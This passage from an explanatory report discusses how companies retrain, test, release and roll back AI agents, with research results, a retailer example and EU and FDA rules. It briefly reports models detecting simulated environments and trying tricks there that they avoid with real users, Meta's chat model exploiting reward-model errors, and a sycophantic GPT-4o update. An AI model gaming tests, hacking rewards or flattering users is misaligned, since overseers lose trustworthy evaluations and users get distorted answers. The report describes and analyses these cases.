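Putting earlier cases in the context window left the agent slightly worse than no training. REINFORCE++ and PPO are policy-gradient methods that learn from scores and don't need several attempts at the same case. Self-distillation did best, probably because it learns from written feedback, which can explain what went wrong. Its 75.2% includes scenarios the model had already trained on, so the 61.2% is a better guide to new cases. That is still more than twice the untrained rate.

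With REINFORCE++, results improved as Fallah and colleagues reused older cases, raising the age limit from 1 update to 5 and then 25. At a limit of 50 updates, training collapsed because too many cases came from earlier versions of the agent that behaved differently from the current one. Self-distillation still worked at that limit.

These results come from one adversarial task and one small model. A program scored each conversation immediately and accurately, so the experiment left out the late and misleading feedback that makes learning from live use difficult. It also measured forgetting only across the five groups, so it did not test whether learning to resist manipulation made the agent worse at ordinary requests or too suspicious of honest customers.

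### Learning without ratings

Most of a customer's reaction to an agent comes as text. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains the agent on the message or tool result that follows each action. A judge model reads this response and votes several times on whether the action was good, bad or neutral, and the majority vote becomes the reward. If the message contains a correction, such as "you should have checked the order date first", the judge turns it into a short hint. Training then uses self-distillation, with the hint in place of a worked example.

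Every scored action produces a reward, while hints are rarer but more informative. A bad hint can pull the model towards replies it would almost never write, which makes training unstable. The system therefore chooses the hint that least changes the model's most likely next words, and limits how much any one word can count. It also uses a clipped update, with limits of 0.8 and 1.28.

To test this, Wang and colleagues had Qwen3-32B play three users of OpenClaw, an agent that works on a person's own computer. A student wanted homework answers that didn't look like AI writing, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. A model with 4 billion weights trained after every 16 samples. The table shows the average number of sessions it needed before its first reply suited the user three times in a row.

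| Method | One model shared by three users | A separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Rewards only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0, which stores written memories | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee, which also stores memories | 14.9 | 15.1 |

When each user had a separate model, changing the weights was no faster than keeping written notes. It was faster only when the three users shared a model, which means one user's text could influence what another sees. The preferences were also simple. A comment counted as friendly if it contained phrases such as "well done!", and grading counted as detailed if it had at least 100 tokens. One sentence of instructions might have achieved the same result from the next session.

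The simulated users also complained reliably and fairly. A real customer may reply angrily to a correct refusal, and a judge that hasn't been given the 14-day rule would score the refusal as a mistake.

*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to improve a model without scores. The model reads records of its past work and adds general lessons to a running list. Self-distillation then teaches it to apply the lessons without having the list in its context window. During this training, the model writes single replies to saved, partly finished cases, so the company that trains it doesn't need access to the customer's systems. The improved model then handles new cases, and the process repeats.

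Dong and colleagues tested the method on two small text games whose rules the models had to discover. In Sokoban, which involves pushing a box to a target, a model with 4 billion weights won 7.5% of games at first, 18.2% with the lessons in its context window, and 21.4% after one round of training on them. With raw records instead of lessons, it won only 10.9% with the records in its context window and 7.8% after training on them. In Frozen Lake, a maze with holes, a model with 1.7 billion weights raised its win rate from 7.3% to 31.1% using its own lessons, but only to 22.7% using lessons from a larger model. The researchers suggest that the larger model's strategies were beyond the smaller one's abilities.

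The trained model also kept its ability to follow general instructions, whereas training on replies written with the lessons in view weakened that ability. But the rules of both games never changed, and even at its best score the model lost more than two-thirds of its games on a grid of nine squares. Each round used at least 1,280 records.

This method appeals to the retailer because staff can read the lessons before training. They could delete a customer's name, or a lesson the model had drawn from old cases, such as "returns are allowed for 30 days". Without that check, the method would not stop a false lesson from entering the weights, because no reward measures whether the lessons are right.

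In these experiments, changing the weights mostly worked better than adding text, but the models were small and the text methods fairly basic. *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* reports a different result with a method that leaves the weights unchanged. The method stores past cases and finds similar ones when a new case arrives. It then estimates which actions worked better than average and adjusts the model's output probabilities directly. It outperformed fine-tuning methods on WebArena, a test of web tasks, and Jericho, a set of text games, at less than a thirtieth of the cost.

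### The case for never stopping

Behdin and colleagues want agents to keep learning as long as they receive usable rewards, because freezing an agent's behaviour wastes the information in those rewards. They build on *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023), which defines continual reinforcement learning as the setting in which the best agents never stop learning.

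Behdin and colleagues' strongest commercial example is the ride company Lyft, which in 2021 began updating its matching of drivers and passengers from live results. Each match moves a driver, which changes the matches possible next, and a model trained on last month's records can't fully predict these changes. Drivers completed millions of additional rides a year, and annual revenue rose by more than $30 million. Lyft tested the system by switching between the old and new methods over time. The system wasn't a language model, though, so it had no conversations to memorize and no broad set of earlier skills to lose.

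Cursor Tab is the other main example, but its results compare a new model with an older one, so they don't show whether continuous updating helps. They would look the same if Cursor had trained for a month and then stopped.

The argument also proves less about weights than it first seems to. Behdin and colleagues accept that periodic retraining is a form of continual learning, and that learning from text in the context window could count as one. They object to people deciding when and how the agent changes. The retailer has good reason to want people to decide, because its customers' reactions would reward the agent for giving late refunds. Behdin and colleagues limit their claim to rewards that a company can trust, and for refunds the retailer has none that arrives quickly.

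A fixed agent gets worse as the world changes if nobody maintains it. Proponents of continuous updating use this to answer the safety objection, arguing that a fixed agent isn't safe either. But the retailer can correct documents and tools within a day without changing the weights, and it can test those weights thoroughly because they stay fixed.

### The case for simulated practice

Other researchers prefer to rebuild tasks from past records and train the agent on them offline. Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, turn traces into a reference book of tool formats, recorded facts and inferred rules, which a language model uses to imitate the original system. Across nine environments, this method predicted the system's responses better than ordinary prompting did, and the agent's actions were more often valid when the researchers replayed them in the real system.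 A valid action can still be wrong, such as a refund issued too late. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) uses a language model to invent plausible tool results without access to the real system's data.

Simulation allows many attempts at each case, and a failed attempt uses only computing time. It can also prepare an agent for a change before it happens, whereas live training has to wait for customers affected by the change. A month before its new 14-day return period takes effect, the retailer could apply it in the simulation and let the agent practise.

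A simulation's main weakness is that it repeats the past unless someone edits it. One built from last year's traces would still approve refunds on day 20. Agents can also learn to recognise a simulation. Cassano says that Cursor's models sometimes detect a fake environment and try tricks there that they don't use with real users.

Cursor's practice suggests that live training works best as a late addition. Cassano says a model has to be good before people will use it and give feedback, so Cursor teaches reasoning and tool use in simulation first. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor. Cassano also says live training is currently inefficient because computers are idle between user interactions. For a product similar to Tab, GitHub works in batches, training dozens of candidate models a month and testing the best on a small share of live requests.

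AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), based on a talk by Cursor's Lee Robinson, describes a compromise in which users' live reactions guide training but are not used directly as the reward. Cursor uses complaints and A/B tests to find where its model is weak, and engineers then build tests and practice tasks for those weaknesses.

### Where each approach is stronger

| Condition | Favours live updating | Favours simulation or batches |
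|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Millions of similar interactions a day | Thousands of varied cases a week |
| Feedback | Trustworthy within minutes or hours | Late, biased or missing |
| Reversibility | The user can ignore or undo a mistake | A mistake costs money or hurts someone |

Code suggestions meet all three conditions for live updating. A programmer sees the suggestion at once and can reject it without harm, and Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour. As coding agents take on longer tasks, that feedback will come less often, and Jackson and colleagues expect they will need to adapt their cycle.

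The retailer meets none of these conditions. In five hours it handles about 300 cases, which include roughly 15 customer ratings and one or two disputed faults. Even confirming an improvement as small as Cursor's, such as a fall in the error rate from 10% to 9.7%, would take about 155,000 cases for each version, or a total of 31 weeks of the retailer's entire traffic.

Waiting for better feedback would defeat the purpose of updating continuously. If the accounts department reverses a refund after four weeks, a five-hour cycle would have produced 134 newer versions of the agent by then. But if the retailer trained on fast feedback alone, it would rely mainly on thumbs and replies, which favour approving everything.

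Speed also conflicts with protecting customers' data. Reading 300 cases at five minutes each takes 25 hours of staff time, five times as long as the update cycle. Holding cases back for a few weeks, so that deletion requests can arrive first, would leave the training data badly out of date. And if a customer asked for deletion after eight weeks, that customer's case would already have influenced about 270 later versions. The retailer couldn't just repeat those updates without the case, because versions that had learned from it also handled later customers.

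The retailer is therefore better off having the agent practise refunds in a test copy of its systems, and using live failures to choose what it practises. It could try faster updates on a job where mistakes do little harm, such as choosing which help articles to show employees, who can tell within seconds whether an article is useful and ignore it if it isn't. With 10,000 cases a week, even a small model for this job would probably need days of clicks, rather than hours, for each update.

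## Testing, releasing and withdrawing an updated agent

Retraining in batches gives the retailer time to test each new version before customers rely on it. The retailer can run the new version on saved cases, try it on a small share of live traffic, and then release it more widely. It also has to keep the current version ready in case the new one goes wrong.

### Tests on recent cases

The first test uses recent cases that the retailer held out of training. If the model had trained on a complaint that a kettle "switches off too early", a correct answer to that complaint might show only that the model had memorized the case.

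The retailer expects about 400 disputed faults every eight weeks. It could train the model on the 300 or so cases from the first six weeks and test it on the other 100. Splitting by date imitates a real release, where the model handles cases newer than its training data. Staff should keep all of one customer's cases on the same side of the split and never base invented training examples on test cases.

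Both versions should answer the same cases, because this makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose the retailer tests them on 400 recent cases of all kinds. The current version gets 320 right and the new one gets 332, a gain of 3 percentage points. If each version had answered a different 400 cases, the margin of error on that gain would be 5.4 points. But if both answered the same cases, and only the new version was right on 20 of them and only the current version on 8, the margin is 2.6 points, so the gain is probably real.

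A test becomes less reliable the more often it is reused. If the retailer tries 20 equally good candidates on 400 cases, and each is right about 80% of the time, the best score will on average be almost 4 percentage points too high by luck alone, assuming the candidates' errors are unrelated. The retailer should choose among candidates with one set of cases and test the winner on another.

Test cases also go out of date. A case written under the old 30-day rule would mark a correct refusal on day 20 as a failure, so staff have to relabel the tests whenever a rule changes. Staff will also reasonably want to train the agent on test cases it failed, but they then have to replace each of those cases in the test set with a new one.

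Automatic graders can also become less accurate over time. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta repeatedly retrained a model that plays characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. A reward model trained on comparisons collected up to September 2024 agreed with people on 72.5% of comparisons from its latest batch, but on only 56–58% from three later batches, when guessing would give 50%. Adding December's comparisons to the training data raised accuracy on that month's batch from 61.9% to 74.2%. Part of the gap may reflect quirks of each batch rather than changing conversations, but either way an old grader is unreliable for evaluating a new version.

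Poor labels can hide an improvement too. When Meta tested its reward models against one annotator's choice per comparison, training seemed to make almost no difference. On comparisons where three annotators agreed, training raised accuracy from 66.8% to about 71%. The retailer should have several people label each test case. It shouldn't just drop the cases they disagree about, since these may be the hardest for its agent.

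### Tests on old cases, safety and leakage

A regression test checks whether a new version still does what earlier versions did well. The retailer could keep 400 test cases for each main task, such as tracking a parcel or correcting an address, and update the expected answers when its rules change.

A small test can't confirm that an update meets a strict limit on how far performance may fall. If two equally good versions differ on 20 of 400 cases, the margin of error is about 2.2 points, so the test can rule out a fall of 3 points but not one of 2. The retailer should set the limit before it sees the results, and test more cases if the result is uncertain.

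A company should also test an updated agent on tasks that matter to its own customers. By the time Meta launched its character chat, the model scored 50.5% on a hard maths benchmark, compared with 68.0% for the Llama model it came from. On a programming benchmark, it scored 66.6%, compared with 86.0%. Meta could accept those losses in a product for casual conversation, but a company whose agent calculates refunds might not be able to.

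Safety tests should include harmful requests, messages about injuries, and customers who insist on something false. The last case checks for sycophancy, which OpenAI did not test for before releasing its sycophantic GPT-4o update. To check for leakage, the retailer can repeat the canary tests with invented codes.

Some failures, such as telling a customer to keep using a kettle that burned her, should block a release even if they happen only once. Agents act with some randomness, so staff should run each of these cases several times. Even after 300 runs without a failure, the failure rate could still be up to 1%, so the retailer still needs the date check in its refund tool and the rule that sends injury reports to a person.

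Microsoft recommends similar conditions for releasing agents on Foundry. A new version must preserve scores in existing categories, pass every critical safety and business check, and stay within limits on cost and delay. The customer has to supply much of the process, including correct answers checked by people, a safe copy of the tools, and the script that determines whether a version passes.

### A trial on live traffic

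Saved cases can't show how customers will respond to a new version's messages, so the next step is to send the new version a small share of live conversations. Engineers call this a canary release. The term is unrelated to the "canaries" in leakage tests, which are invented secrets.

A small trial limits the harm from a serious mistake. If the new version approved every late return, a trial on 5% of traffic would produce about 15 wrong refunds a week instead of 300. The retailer could also have a person approve every refund in the trial, which would take about 25 minutes a week for roughly 50 cases at 30 seconds each.

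Suppose the agent normally makes mistakes in 10% of cases. Staff read all 500 trial cases, which takes about 42 hours, and withdraw the new version if they find 70 or more errors. If the new version is as good as the old one, the chance of a false alarm is well under 1%. If its error rate has risen to 16%, staff will withdraw it about 90% of the time. A trial of 500 cases will probably miss a fault that occurs once in 1,000 cases.

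| Stage | Cases | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Recent cases | 400, plus 100 disputed faults | No improvement on the task the training was for |
| Old cases | 400 for each main task | The test can't rule out a fall of 3 points |
| Safety and leakage | 300 runs of critical cases, plus canaries | A critical failure, or memorized codes |
| Small trial | 5% of traffic for a week | A leak, an unauthorized action, or 70 errors |
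| Even split | Half of traffic | Fewer cases resolved correctly |
| Full release | All traffic | The same faults as in the trial |

### How long an A/B test takes

The even split is an A/B test, in which software randomly assigns customers to the old or new version. The number of cases each group needs is roughly

n = 16p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the usual success rate and d is the smallest change the company wants to detect, written as a fraction. The number 16 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of that size, with a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed.

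Suppose the retailer's agent resolves 70% of cases. Detecting a change of one percentage point requires 16 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.01² = 33,600 cases in each group, or 67,200 in total, which is almost seven weeks of the retailer's traffic. Detecting a three-point change requires about 3,700 cases per group, which takes less than a week. The same tests take much longer if only 10% of traffic goes to the new version.

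| Change to detect | Cases per group, even split | Time, even split | Time, 10% on the new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,344 | 2 days | 5 days |
| 3 points | 3,733 | 5 days | 2 weeks |
| 1 point | 33,600 | 7 weeks | 19 weeks |
| 0.5 points | 134,400 | 27 weeks | 75 weeks |

A company that has the retailer's traffic and retrains every week can't properly test each version this way. In one week, an even split can reliably detect only changes of about 2.6 points or more. Airbnb's retraining raised the correctness of replies by about 3 points, which a one-week test might detect. Detecting a half-point gain would take so much longer that the next version would replace the one being tested long before the test ended. Cursor can release every five hours partly because it has far more traffic.

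Weekly releases can also hide a slow decline. If each version is 0.3 points worse than the last, no weekly test is likely to detect the change, but after ten releases the agent has lost 3 points. The retailer could keep 10% of customers on an older version that uses up-to-date documents, and compare the newest version with it. Two weeks of comparison would be enough to detect the three-point loss. Weekly testing also produces false alarms. In a year of 52 releases with no real change, two or three tests would show an apparent gain or loss.

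Given these numbers, retraining every eight weeks suits the retailer better. The retailer can then run an even split for seven weeks if a one-point change matters, or for one week if only larger changes do. It should set the length in advance, because checking daily and stopping at the first good result makes false alarms more likely. Even a short test should cover a whole week, since weekend customers may have different problems.

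The measure of success matters as much as the number of cases. The retailer should count late refunds as failures even if the customer doesn't come back. If it counts other cases as resolved after seven days without further contact, it has to wait a week after the last cases before counting the results. It should also assign customers, rather than individual cases, to a version of the agent so that no one switches between versions. A customer with five cases then provides less information than five customers with one case each, so the test may need more cases than the formula gives.

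### Meta's fifteen versions

Nie and colleagues' account of Meta's character chat is one of the most detailed public records of repeated releases. It covers 15 versions, seven before the public launch in July 2024 and eight between August 2024 and April 2025. For each version, Meta collected conversations, had annotators compare replies, trained new reward models, and then trained the chat model with supervised examples, DPO and reinforcement learning. It kept test conversations separate from training conversations and renewed them periodically. Meta deployed only models that passed automatic safety checks and withstood testers' attempts to provoke bad behaviour.

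Before launch, Meta relied mainly on human comparisons. Annotators preferred version 3 to GPT-4o in 37.4% of comparisons, and version 7 in 46.2%. After launch, Meta ran a seven-day A/B test of each version, typically with 10% of traffic in each group. It measured breadth (the average share of days on which people used the service) and depth (average use among those who used it).

Seven of the eight released versions improved on both measures. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. These results are for three of the versions:

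| Version | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | +4.47% | +18.2% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% |

Random assignment makes these results good evidence that the new versions changed how much people used the service, but retraining wasn't the only cause. Version 9 introduced images on request. Version 10 began to offer images without a request, and Nie and colleagues call this the main source of version 10's gain. A week is also too short to show whether people lose interest once a version is no longer new.

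Meta was right to report breadth as well as depth, because depth alone can mislead. Suppose 50 users chat for ten minutes and 50 for two, an average of six. If a new version drives away half of the two-minute users, the average among the rest rises to 7.3 minutes, although total use falls.

#### Why version 12 failed

Before each release, Meta used reward models to compare the new version's replies with the old version's. The win rate is how often the reward models preferred the new version, so 50% means no difference. Version 12's win rate was 70.7% on user traffic, well above the usual 50–65%, but only 43.7% on internal traffic. When real users tried it, breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9%.

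Nie and colleagues conclude that training had exploited errors in the reward model. Emoji use had also jumped in versions 11 and 12. Before the release, one of the two win rates showed an improvement and the other a decline, so a rule requiring both to improve would have stopped version 12.

Meta afterwards set a ceiling of 65% on the reward-model win rate, with 60% as the ideal. It now treats an unusually high score as a warning, as well as a large gap between the two scores. Versions 13 to 15 stayed within the limit, and engagement rose again. Three versions don't prove that the ceiling worked, especially since Meta also changed its training data and its instructions to annotators to reduce emojis. The 65% figure also depends on Meta's reward models, so a retailer that copied it might reject a version that scored higher only because it had learned the new return period.

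Engagement in social chat also differs from benefit to the user. Someone may chat for longer because they enjoy the character or because stopping has become hard, and neither of Meta's measures distinguishes the two. In customer support, more engagement may even be a bad sign, since a customer who needs ten messages to get a refund is more engaged than one who needs two. The retailer can copy Meta's random assignment and separate test data, but it has to measure correct decisions rather than engagement.

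### Going back to an earlier version

A rollback replaces a faulty version with an earlier one. To make this possible, the retailer should give each release a single number and record under it the underlying model, adapter, instructions, tools and software settings, along with the training cases and test results. Each trace should include the release number so that staff can find every case the faulty version handled.

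The retailer has to restore the earlier versions of all the parts together because the parts depend on one another. Suppose it shortens its instructions about faulty goods because the new adapter has learned to recognise such goods. If it then restores only the old adapter, the agent has neither the new adapter's training nor the full instructions.

When the retailer goes back to an earlier release, it should keep its current policies, prices and stock data. If the earlier release included the 30-day returns policy, restoring everything would bring back the 300 wrong refunds a week. The retailer should test the earlier version with the current policies and data before it needs to switch. It should also check any memories that the faulty version wrote, because they stay in the database after the model is replaced.

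An earlier version may also be unusable. Its adapter may contain the case of a customer who has since asked for deletion, or the vendor may have retired the underlying model. The retailer should therefore keep one release that it has cleared for use, even if this is only the original model with longer instructions.

The retailer should decide in advance what will trigger a withdrawal and who can order one outside office hours. Software can switch back to the previous version automatically if the agent reveals another customer's details or tries to exceed a refund limit. Staff should investigate a rise in complaints before withdrawing the new version, because the cause may be a problem that affects both versions, such as a broken delivery service. If complaints rise only among customers using the new version, that version is the likely cause.

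A rollback can't undo what the faulty version of the agent has already done. The bank may have paid a refund, a parcel may have left the warehouse, and a customer may have read someone else's phone number. Staff have to find those cases and repair what they can, for example by honouring a mistaken promise of a refund, cancelling a parcel that hasn't left, or telling the person whose details leaked. They should also keep the faulty version's actions out of the next training batch, except as corrected examples.

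For actions that are hard to reverse, a delay is more useful than a rollback. The retailer could hold every refund from a new version for 24 hours. If staff notice a fault in that time, they can still stop the payments, though honest customers wait a day longer.

### The EU's rules on systems that change

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for high-risk systems. These include systems for hiring, education and law enforcement, as well as safety components of some regulated products. The retailer's support agent is probably not high-risk, but a tool that ranks the retailer's job applicants would be.

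An amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI has postponed these duties. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the duties for systems in listed areas such as hiring will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) gives 2 August 2028 as the date for systems covered by product safety laws.

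Before a high-risk system goes into use, its provider must show that it meets the AI Act's requirements, a process called a conformity assessment. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. The amended text published in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines this as a later change that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

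According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, a change to a system that keeps learning doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation. A company could therefore plan regular retraining, with limits on how much performance may change, and include the plan in its first assessment.

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) applies these rules to a retailer's hiring tool. Using the tool to assess existing employees for promotion, with new data and a video feature, would probably be a substantial modification. Retraining it on the latest twelve months of applications is harder to classify, because this might change its relative accuracy across groups of applicants. CERRE, a research centre whose series had support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, asks the Commission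 for lists of examples. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the law doesn't specify how detailed a plan for future changes must be.

A small update to one system can cause problems in another that uses its output. CERRE describes a hospital in which one system scores patients' risk and another uses the scores to set its alarms. Retraining the first on newer patients may improve it but make the second less reliable, even though the second hasn't changed. The retailer would face the same problem if its fraud software used the support agent's notes, so it should test both systems before releasing an updated agent.

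The Act also addresses feedback loops, in which a system's outputs influence the data it later learns from. As quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, it requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs will affect later inputs. Suppose the hiring tool wrongly ranks older applicants low, so the retailer hires few of them. If the retailer then retrains the tool only on people it hired, the data will contain little evidence to correct the mistake. The retailer could reduce the problem by having people assess a random sample of applicants without seeing the tool's ranking.

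The Act generally exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. CERRE notes that high-risk systems have a regulated route for such tests, but that it is less clear how the exemption applies to ordinary A/B tests of other systems. A company with a high-risk system should settle which rules apply to a live trial before it sends any applicants to the new version.

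### Advance approval for medical software in the US

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical software seek approval for future changes when they apply to sell the software. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that companies describe the planned changes, explain how they will develop and test them, and assess their effects. Once the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application.

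The FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar on an earlier version of these recommendations, gives the example of software that highlights possible cancers during imaging. The maker's plan allows retraining for speed as long as accuracy stays above a set level. The maker can therefore release an update that is 20% faster and equally accurate without a new application, but needs one to use the software with a different dose of the imaging drug, because the plan didn't include that change. The FDA advises makers to propose only a few specific changes and to set clear limits on automatic updates.

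In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) compared the first version of Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose a lung disease from scans, with an update that also uses age, sex and lung capacity. Both versions diagnosed the same 300 patients, none of whom were in the training data. The plan allowed the update only if tests could rule out a fall of 10 points or more.

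The updated software identified 44.6% of patients with the disease, up from 41.0%, and correctly ruled out 88.0% of other patients, up from 86.6%. These figures imply that the versions disagreed on ten patients and that the new one was right about eight of them. If the versions were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would happen about 11% of the time. The study shows that the update met its ten-point limit, but it is weak evidence that the new version is better. That limit is also loose for software that finds fewer than half of the patients with the disease. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes Fibresolve. The scans date from 2005 to 2018, so the test provides little evidence about performance on newer scanners. The company kept the first version in use for patients without a lung capacity measurement.

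Few makers use these plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices authorized from 2023 to 2025 had one. The researchers who did the count call this a missed opportunity and suspect there are barriers not yet identified. One barrier may be that a maker has to predict its changes before it has seen how the device fails in use. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* makes this point about a similar European proposal, and reports that the cost of reassessment often leads makers to sell software that doesn't change.
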